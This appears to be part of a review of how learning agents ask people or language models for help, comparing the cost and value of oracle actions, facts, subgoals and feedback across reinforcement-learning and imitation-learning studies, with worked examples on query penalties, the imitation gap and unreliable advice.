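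Demonstrating isn't always the harder job. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of feedback from 144 people online. Half of them helped with landing a simulated spacecraft, and the other half with captioning images. They could:

- show the right behaviour, by flying the craft with four controls or typing a caption
- give a flight or caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
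- choose the better of two flights or captions
- mark the best part of a flight, or the part of an image that best justified a caption

Marking the best part took the longest in both tasks, and people rated it the most demanding and frustrating. Demonstrating was among the easiest, and the spacecraft group preferred it to the other methods. Nguyen's objection that teachers must first master what the agent can do is weak when the agent has only four actions.

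Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, since slow reactions suggest that the main task takes up a lot of attention. People reacted more slowly when they flew the craft than when they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although they didn't rate flying as significantly harder. In the caption task, reactions were fastest during the job that people rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that this job took longer and so may have given people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Either way, ratings, reaction times and answer times don't measure quite the same thing.

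In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people each trained two agents to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak. One agent learned from spoken directions ("up", "down", "left" and "right"), and the other learned from praise and criticism of what it had just done. People gave the two agents about the same number of inputs, but the agent that took directions needed less training time, earned more reward and caused less frustration. Participants also rated it as more intelligent and found its use of their input clearer.

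The difference lay mainly in how the agents responded. People became frustrated when they felt powerless, couldn't see how the agent was using their input, or didn't see it act on the input immediately. The agent that took directions followed them at once and kept going the same way for several steps. In a simulated test where each direction lasted five steps, "down" and "right" were enough for a ten-step route. Directions that last this long favour oracle actions, because a fact then has to replace more steps to save any time.

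Krening and Feigh also found a case in which using a simulated teacher gave a misleading result. The teacher offered advice on a random 20% of steps, and an agent that followed each direction for five steps did worse than one that followed it for a single step. The five-step agent walked into walls, and the simulated teacher often failed to correct it, whereas a person would have noticed and told it to turn.

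People don't necessarily see questions as a burden. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people preferred teaching a robot that asked questions to teaching one that only received examples. They thought the robot that asked questions was more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. However, Cakmak and Thomaz report from earlier work that people don't enjoy a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore those they consider bad.

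No study appears to have had the same people answer all five kinds of request on the same task. None of these studies compared the time it takes to give a single oracle action with the time it takes to give a subgoal, and none timed activity descriptions. The Minecraft experiment measured how long experts took to answer questions in free text, but didn't compare this with giving single actions. The studies also took place in sessions that people had set aside for teaching, so they didn't measure how long it takes to return to other work, which is the number the break-even example depends on most.

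### Prices based on information

Without such measurements, a designer has to set query costs another way. *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases them on how much information the answer gives. Its agent, TANDEM, has to find a particular object in a simulated building, such as the right laptop among several. TANDEM uses a language model to plan its route and word its questions, which fall into four types.

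| What the agent asks about | Penalty | Relative increase in the chance of success needed to justify asking |
|---|---|---|
| What the object looks like | 0.182 | 20% |
| Which room or area it is in | 0.162 | 18% |
| Which way to go | 0.240 | 27% |
| Whether an object in view is the right one | 0.103 | 11% |

An agent that fails scores zero. An agent that succeeds scores

exp(−sum of the penalties for its questions)

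and the average over all tasks is the Weighted Success Rate. An agent that asks one question of each type has total penalties of 0.687, so a success is worth exp(−0.687), or about half a point.

Because each penalty multiplies the score, the value of a question depends on how well the agent would do without it. If the agent has a 20% chance of success without asking, asking the way is worthwhile only if the answer raises that chance above about 25%. If the chance is above 79% without asking, the agent should never ask the way, since even certain success wouldn't make up for the penalty.

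To set the penalties, Zhao and colleagues used a small language model to pick out cues such as colours, room names and directions from 18,385 instructions, dialogues and object descriptions in five navigation datasets. They also had it rate how important each cue was and how much it would narrow the search. They combined the ratings into a score for each type of question and rescaled the scores into penalties. The most informative answers carry the largest penalties because they leave the agent less of the navigation to do itself.

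These penalties measure how much information each answer gives away and don't account for the time it takes the person to answer. The two could easily differ. Confirming that a laptop is the right one has the smallest penalty, but the person has to look at what the agent's camera shows. Naming the room has a larger penalty, though the laptop's owner might do it from memory.

The penalties still help expose unnecessary questions. The researchers tested several earlier agents both when they could ask freely at every step and when they used TANDEM's procedure, in which the agent sees the penalties, its remaining budget and the answers it already has. With TANDEM's procedure, an agent called GTA asked 3.44 questions per task instead of 8.25, while its success rate hardly changed (26.0% instead of 26.7%). Its Weighted Success Rate rose from 6.4% to 15.9%.

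Another agent, COIN, went from asking 9.06 questions to asking 2.61, and its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. It had stopped asking for directions altogether, while GTA still asked for them about once per task. This suggests that directions were among the useful answers.

TANDEM succeeded in 35.3% of tasks when it could ask questions and 20.0% when it could not. Its Weighted Success Rate was 21.4% with questions and 14.2% without. Under the formula, an agent that asks nothing should have a weighted rate equal to its success rate, 20.0%. The 14.2% matches the penalty for one question about appearance and one about the room, apparently applied because this version received a full description of the object at the start. Without that penalty, asking would raise the weighted rate by only 1.4 points. A language model with access to hidden data answered all the questions.

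### One person, several agents

A fixed penalty also ignores whatever else the person has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, built a mathematical model in which several agents share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search its records for the information or get on with work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimize the total of four costs:

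- a cost for every period in which a task remains unfinished
- a cost for each search
- a fee for each question sent, which represents the interruption
- a fee for each answer, which represents the time it takes

An agent that finds the information while its question is still waiting can withdraw the question, in which case only the interruption fee applies.

Suppose an agent has finished everything else but still needs one piece of information. There is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The person is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, while an answer and a period of delay each cost 1. The agent should ask immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. Even if an interruption costs 60, the agent should ask after six failed searches.

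An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. Suppose a single search has a 50% chance of settling the matter, and interrupting the person carries a penalty of 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. If the person is free, it works while it gets the answer, and if not, it searches. This policy has the lowest total penalty even though the person has to answer 75% of the time, so asking few questions is not always a sign of a well-designed agent.

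In the model, which question a person should answer first also depends on what else is waiting, so they can't simply rank questions by urgency. Suppose question A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while question B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, they should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for the third question.

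Calculating the best policy becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks, then add up the delays that the tasks in each pair cause each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its costs were 18 to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and takes the person the same amount of time, so it can help an agent decide when to ask but not which kind of help to ask for.

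### Asking when progress stalls

SPARQ, a method from *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025), is a simpler way to limit how often an agent asks a person for help during training. The agent asks if its progress has worsened by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, provided it has query budget left and a fixed period has passed since its last query. The researchers call this help "feedback", but in their algorithm the agent replaces its own action with the oracle's, so it is asking which action to take.

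In their test, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube. The oracle was a program.

| When the agent asks | Success | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random steps | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as many queries as an agent that always asked, but an agent that asked at random times did just as well with slightly fewer. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help was about equally useful at many moments. They still favour SPARQ because it spreads its queries more evenly, which they expect to be less tiring for a person. But if a person has to stop other work for each query, five in a row may take less of their time than five spread over an afternoon.

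### Language models in the person's place

Another way to spare people is to send the questions to a language model. In When2Ask, from *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an agent in a grid world gets subgoals such as "pick up the yellow key" from a language model. The agent carries them out with ready-made skills and learns by reinforcement learning when to ask for a new subgoal. It is penalized for asking only if the model repeats the current subgoal.

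The hardest of the five grid tasks had several keys, and the agent needed the one that matched the colour of the locked door.

| When the agent asks | Queries per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| When it reaches a subgoal or runs out of time for it | 2.0 | 43% |
| At every step | 62.0 | 49% |
| At random, on half the steps | 23.8 | 81% |
| When the learned policy chooses | 3.3 | 83% |

In the other four tasks, asking at every step worked about as well as the learned policy but took roughly six to eight times as many queries. In this task, it did much worse, probably because each extra query gave the language model another chance to replace a good plan with a bad one. The model couldn't see the room and received only a short text listing the objects in view. Hu and colleagues show a case in which that text left out something the model needed to know.

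*WhatWhen2Ask* (Thirumalai, 2025) lets an agent ask for help when it has little confidence in its own choice. The agent can consult two models that process images, a smaller open one (BLIP-2) and a larger commercial one (GPT-4o), and it filters their hints before using them. In a simulated home, its success rate rose from 38% to 54%, with queries on fewer than 6% of the steps.

These penalties and limits suit a helper that charges by the query and takes a moment to reply, but they would need to change for a person. When2Ask, for example, lets the agent ask without penalty whenever the answer changes its plan, although a person has to think just as hard about a new plan as about an old one. As Krening and Feigh point out, a simulated helper never gets frustrated, so experiments like these can't show when an agent has asked too much.

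A language model can also answer only from general knowledge and what the agent reports. It may supply the fact that a locked door needs a key, but it can't determine which of two red cups someone wants, and it has no authority to approve a payment on their behalf.

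## What each kind of request does for the policy

An agent can do well while someone answers its questions and fail as soon as they leave, so a single success rate is not enough to judge its policy. Four measures matter:

- how often the agent succeeds with the helper present
- how often it succeeds once the helper has gone
- how often it succeeds in new places or on new tasks
- how much it loses when some of the answers are wrong

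The results depend on what the agent asks for and on whether it uses the answer as a training label or as an input.

### The imitation gap in the box game

Copying an all-seeing expert in the box game leaves the agent with a success rate of 25%, and the arithmetic of imitation learning shows why. Suppose the agent gives the four boxes probabilities q₁ to q₄, which add up to 1. Imitation learning typically penalizes it by −ln q for the box that the expert opened. The toy is in each box a quarter of the time, so the average penalty is

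−¼ (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln q₃ + ln q₄)

The average penalty is lowest, at 1.39, when every q is ¼, so the agent that best imitates the expert picks a box at random. An agent that gave the blue box 97% and each of the others 1% would have an average penalty of 3.46.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. Perfect copying produces the policy

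π(o) = E[π*(s) | o]

where o is what the agent observes and π*(s) is what the expert does in the true state s. In other words, the agent averages the expert's choices over all the states that look the same to it. The imitation gap is the difference between this averaged policy and the expert's.

### Poisoned Doors

Copying does no harm in the box game, because an agent can't do better than 25% without help. Weihs and colleagues designed a game, Poisoned Doors, in which copying the expert is worse than ignoring it.

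In the version with four doors, one door has a lock whose code never changes, and the reward behind it is always 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two a penalty of 2, and the good door changes from episode to episode. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. An agent that doesn't know should learn the code and collect 1 every time. If it copies the expert, it opens one of the unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. With N doors, the average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which is about −1.56 for ten doors.

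| How the agent trained | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 |
| Imitation and reward combined | −0.17 |
| Recorded demonstrations | −0.09 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

Starting with imitation and switching to reward later doesn't solve the problem, because the agent first has to unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance.

ADVISOR, the researchers' own method, decides in each state how much to trust the expert. It trains a second, auxiliary policy purely to imitate the expert from what the agent can see. If this policy predicts the expert's action well, the agent can probably copy it too. The training loss is

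w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), with w = e^(−αd)

where d measures how far the auxiliary policy is from the expert's, and α is a constant. When the agent chooses among the three unlocked doors, the auxiliary policy can do no better than a third for each, so d is ln 3, or about 1.1. If α is 4, w is about 0.01 and the agent learns almost entirely from reward. Agents trained on reward alone never found the code, so the expert must still have helped ADVISOR somewhere, presumably with the code itself.

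In realistic simulated buildings, ADVISOR also did better at reaching given coordinates, succeeding in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. On the harder task of finding a given kind of object, reward alone did slightly better than ADVISOR (31.6% against 29.9%), while imitation alone succeeded in only 13.6% of episodes.

An agent that could ask which door is good would earn 2 in every episode, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty is below 1, even for an agent that knows the code.

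### Experts who never need to look

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses an old puzzle called TigerDoor to illustrate a further problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the correct door and can first listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Its best policy is to listen and then open the correct door, for a total reward of 0.9. An expert who already knows where the tiger is never listens, so an agent that copies this expert never listens either and averages 0.5.

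Listening is effectively a query, so agents that could ask a person have the same problem. An expert who knows everything never needs to ask, so an agent can't learn to ask by imitating that expert. ZeroHero's agent could learn to ask questions by imitation only because its expert also had to ask.

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. In this kind of training, the teacher is a copy of the model that receives an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image. The student sees the whole image and learns to match the teacher's answers. Before training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. Four published methods reduced this to between 7 and 59% of questions. The trained model also agreed with false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often, because it had learned to answer as confidently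 as a teacher with a better view. One of these methods still scored higher than reinforcement learning on the same data, averaging 76.75% on six benchmarks compared with 71.72%.

Their remedy, LEAP, trains the model to get the teacher's view for itself. The model learns when to zoom from its failures when it doesn't zoom, where to zoom from how well its chosen region overlaps with the teacher's, and what to answer from the teacher. The average rose to 82.24%, and the model zoomed on 87% of questions. This works because everything the teacher sees is somewhere in the model's image. The agent in the box game has nothing to zoom in on, so it has to ask.

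A similar problem arises when a language model (the student) learns to reason from a better-informed copy of itself (the teacher). In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model rescued 77% of failed attempts when it saw the reference solution and 37% when it didn't. The student never sees the solution, so at best it can learn the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions that might apply. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, concludes that the harm depends on what the teacher knows. The more the information presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorize it without learning from it.

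Several groups have tried to close the gap by changing the expert. *RAIL* (2026) and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) train the expert using only information the agent can also obtain. Li and colleagues train the expert and agent together, and pull the expert back toward the agent whenever the agent can't imitate it. On simulated robots with noisy sensors, this worked better than training the expert first. In one such test, ADVISOR gained nothing from the expert because it classified the expert as impossible to copy and learned from reward alone.

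These methods prevent the harm a badly matched expert can do, but they don't supply the missing fact. In the box game, an expert who can't see the toy succeeds 25% of the time, the same rate as the agent.

### When copying works anyway

Hidden information matters much less if the agent can infer it. For example, an agent can't tell how fast a robot's leg is moving from a single camera image, but it can from a few images in a row. According to *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), the danger arises when the expert acts very differently in states that the agent can't tell apart.

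In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. When the robots' movements were fully predictable, DAgger with an expert that had access to hidden information gave the best results on all three, and it trained faster than reinforcement learning without that information. When the researchers added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as the noise increased.

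Their theory explains why. Suppose each observation is misleading with a small probability δ. In a predictable world, later observations correct the agent's mistaken belief, and the total loss stays roughly proportional to δ however long the task lasts. In a world that keeps changing at random, old observations soon become useless, and in the worst case the chance of departing from the expert's behaviour grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps. If δ is 1%, a 100-step task is long enough for such departures to become common.

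Experts trained with more motor noise than the agent would face sometimes made better teachers than experts trained for the task itself, probably because they acted more alike in similar states. Oracle actions are therefore good training labels when a robot mainly has to learn how to move, but poor ones when the right move depends on something only the expert knows.

### Where a fact goes further than an action

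An agent that can still ask for help during the task avoids the imitation gap, whether it asks what to do or where the toy is. With either question, it always finds the toy when the helper is present, but only 25% of the time when the helper is absent. For a single decision, asking for a fact has no advantage over asking which action to take.

A fact is more useful if the agent can reuse it. "The toy is in the blue box" still helps if the agent starts from a different corner, or if its next job is to put a second toy beside the first.

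Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each kind of answer is better. In their game, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for every combination of three colours and three textures, and each patch contains three kinds. The value of a mushroom is the value of its colour plus that of its texture. The guide can either name a mushroom to pick or give the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue. (They call the second type of answer a description, but it is a fact about the task, not an activity description.)

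An instruction to pick one kind of mushroom applies only where that kind grows, which is in a third of the 84 possible patches. Knowing the value of a colour helps the tourist choose in three quarters of them. In simulations, the tourist earned more from instructions when visiting only one patch, and more from facts when going on to visit several others alone. The advantage of instructions on a single visit was small because there were only three mushrooms to choose from, and it grew with the number of options.

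People seem to understand this without being told. When 99 participants acted as guides, they favoured instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and facts for those who would visit two or four. A reinforcement learning agent given the participants' messages before it started learning scored 9.4 to 10.2 points below perfect play over 25 choices, depending on how it interpreted the messages. Without them, it scored 12.1 points below.

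### When the agent can't act on the fact

A robot that knows which box holds the toy must still reach it, while the mushroom picker only has to choose. Suppose the trip takes ten moves, any wrong move ends the episode, and the robot makes each move correctly with probability s. If it is told which box to go to, it succeeds with probability s¹⁰. If it isn't told, it also has to guess the box, and its probability of success falls to s¹⁰/4.

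| Chance of making each move correctly | Success without help | Success with the fact | Success with an oracle action at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 3% | 11% | 100% |

Learning the fact always quadruples the agent's success rate, but for the least skilled agent this adds only 8 percentage points. Oracle actions help that agent far more, if the person is willing to answer ten times.

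The navigation experiments support this objection to asking for facts. In new buildings, full descriptions alone helped the agent less than requests that included subgoals, and the agent often couldn't reach even the subgoals. Nguyen and colleagues assume that designers train the execution policy beforehand until its choices closely match the best policy's in at least some situations. Without this common ground between the agent and the assistant, no description could help.

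Advice distillation has the same limit. Watkins and colleagues found that if the agent hadn't properly learned to interpret its advice, the final policy could stop improving before it fully succeeded. Designers can avoid this problem by first using oracle actions to teach the agent skills, then using facts to direct those skills. ZeroHero used this approach to train the agent that surpassed its expert.

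### Which agents can work alone

The designs differ most clearly in what the finished policy still needs from a person.

| Design | Help during training | Help after training |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger and action advising | Oracle actions | None |
| ILIAD | Activity descriptions | None |
| Advice distillation | Directions, places to head for and subgoals | None |
| CUR, GOAL and SUB | Descriptions of places, and subgoals | The same, in every episode |
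| AFK | Facts | Facts, in every episode |
| ZeroHero | Oracle actions and facts | Facts, in every episode |

An agent in the lower half of the table may lose most of its performance when the helper leaves. In new buildings, the navigation agent with CUR, GOAL and SUB would presumably fall from 19.8% success to 3.0%, the rate for an agent with no help, because its execution policy didn't change while it learned to ask.

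The upper half isn't always better, though. When information goes out of date, as the toy's location does, no training method can make the agent independent. Independence is a reasonable aim when the answer stays the same, as with the layout of a building, because asking again wastes a person's time.

Agents that ask for facts could come to rely less on the human if they remembered the facts that stay true. AFK doesn't do this, since it clears its notebook at the start of each episode. It would also need to distinguish facts that hold across episodes, such as the way to the kitchen, from facts that change, such as the toy's location.

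Researchers can measure dependence by retesting a trained agent without its helper. Comparing it with an agent that never had help measures something different, because an agent that could always ask may not have learned things it would otherwise have had to work out. An agent can also learn to act independently without someone watching all of its training. Watkins and colleagues tried having the coach give advice after the agent had finished an attempt. This worked at least as well as live coaching in their mazes, but worse in BabyAI.

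### When answers are wrong

Suppose the helper names the right box 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. An agent that follows every answer finds the toy in 90% of episodes, whether it asked for a fact or an action. Asking now adds 65 percentage points to its success rate, down from 75, so a query with a penalty of 0.7 is no longer worth making.

Asking a second time doesn't help by itself. If the two answers differ, the agent has no reason to prefer either, and its overall success rate stays at 90%. If it can ask a third time and go with the majority, the rate rises to 97.8%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a person who has misremembered the box will probably name the same wrong one every time.

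On longer tasks, an agent that asks for actions is more likely to get at least one wrong answer than an agent that asks for a single fact, but each wrong action may do less harm. If ten oracle actions are each independently right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. A single, equally reliable fact that covers the whole trip has a 90% chance of being right. However, a wrong action may cause only a short detour, because the next answer starts from wherever the agent has ended up. A wrong fact can send the agent to the other end of the building.

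Occasional random mistakes do less harm in labels. If the toy is always in the blue box and 10% of the labels name another box, an agent that picks the box named most often is always right. Labels that are consistently wrong in the same situation do more damage, because the agent learns the mistake and keeps making it after the helper has gone.

Weihs and colleagues tested unreliable labels in two grid worlds by making the expert choose at random whenever the agent got close to the goal. The highest possible reward was 1.

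| How the agent trained | Lava: reliable expert | Lava: unreliable expert | Walls: reliable expert | Walls: unreliable expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Imitation and reward combined | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| ADVISOR | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

Imitation failed almost completely because the bad advice came just where the agent had to finish the task. ADVISOR was much more robust in the lava world, although it wasn't designed for unreliable experts. Its auxiliary policy can't predict random actions, so the agent relies on reward in states where the expert acts randomly.

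A careful expert can still be wrong. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) found that language models made mistakes as teachers even when given a correct solution, and became much less reliable as the material they received grew longer. When the material was long, a teacher given all of it could do worse than one given only part.

People often know when they are unsure, and an agent can take this into account. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had advisers rate squares on a frozen lake before the agent started learning. The lake was a grid of 144 squares, about 20% of them holes, and the agent had to cross it without falling in. Ratings ranged from −2 for a hole to +2 for the goal, and each came with an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

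The agent begins with a 25% chance of moving in each of the four directions. If the adviser is certain that a neighbouring square is a hole, the chance of moving there drops to zero. It drops to 16% at an uncertainty of 0.5, and only to 22% at 0.8. The agent then learns by trial and error, so it can still correct the advice. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 episodes, with 1 for each successful crossing. Without advice, the total was 607.

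| Uncertainty | Program rates every square | Program rates only the holes and the goal | Person rates 10% of squares | Person rates 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

Even very uncertain advice helped, except when the person rated only 5% of the squares. At an uncertainty of 0.2, a person's ratings of about 14 well-chosen squares helped as much as a program's ratings of all 144. The adviser gave these ratings only once, before training, so the finished policy needed no further advice.

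The experiment varied how much the adviser doubted the advice, but not whether the advice was true. It therefore gives good evidence about advisers who admit their doubts, but very little about advisers who are confident and wrong. For example, an adviser who was certain that a safe square was a hole would remove a good move from the agent's starting policy.

If wrong answers reduce an agent's performance only slightly, that can also be a bad sign, as with the agent that kept most of its advantage when its yes-or-no answers became random.

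### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

AFK reached a 100% success rate in its simplest tasks, while the agent with CUR, GOAL and SUB reached 19.8% in new buildings. These rates don't show that AFK's questions are better, because the tasks were so different. AFK's agent moved around a small grid, while the other had to stop at an exact spot in a building it had never seen. The definition of success can differ even between agents in similar photorealistic houses. ADEL's agent only had to stop within three metres of its goal.

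The gain over an agent without help depends on how badly the agent needed help, how well it could already act, and how much its oracle knew, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of question. With AFK's method, the gain ranged from 0.3 percentage points when the agent only had to open a door to 99 when it also had to find a toy behind the door, although it asked the same kind of question in both tasks.

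A fair comparison would use the same task, the same learner and the same number of minutes of human time, and change only the kind of request. No published study appears to have done this, but several come close:

- The comparison of ADEL with DAgger counted answers from programs, not minutes of human time.
- Watkins and colleagues did equalize human time in their 30-minute trials, but they call the results "suggestive not conclusive" and didn't test questions about facts.
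- Krening and Feigh compared directions only with praise and criticism.
- In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people either judged an agent's last action or recommended its next one. The researchers recorded how long each response took, but participants had only two keys to choose from and never gave a fact.
- Sumers and colleagues compared actions with facts on one task, but the guides chose freely between them and gave only one message per tourist.

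In the missing experiment, an agent that already understands all five kinds of answer could search for objects in simulated homes. Each participant would spend 30 minutes on each kind of request, in random order, including time to learn the interface. The agent could make any number of requests in that time. In half of the sessions, participants would also have other work to do, so the 30 minutes would include time lost to interruptions.

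After each session, the researchers would test the agent with and without the helper, in familiar and new homes, and with 10% of the answers replaced by wrong ones. They would also need a version of each agent that asks at random moments. In several of the navigation and household experiments, help at random moments gave much of the benefit, so one design might otherwise score higher only because its agent chose better moments to ask. If the agent needed extra training to understand one kind of answer, the researchers should also count the human time that training took.

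The number of participants needed depends on how much the difference between two kinds of request varies from person to person. If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, about 20 people would be enough to detect an average difference of 10 points with 80% probability. Detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 70. With five kinds of request, 20 people would spend a total of 50 hours answering.
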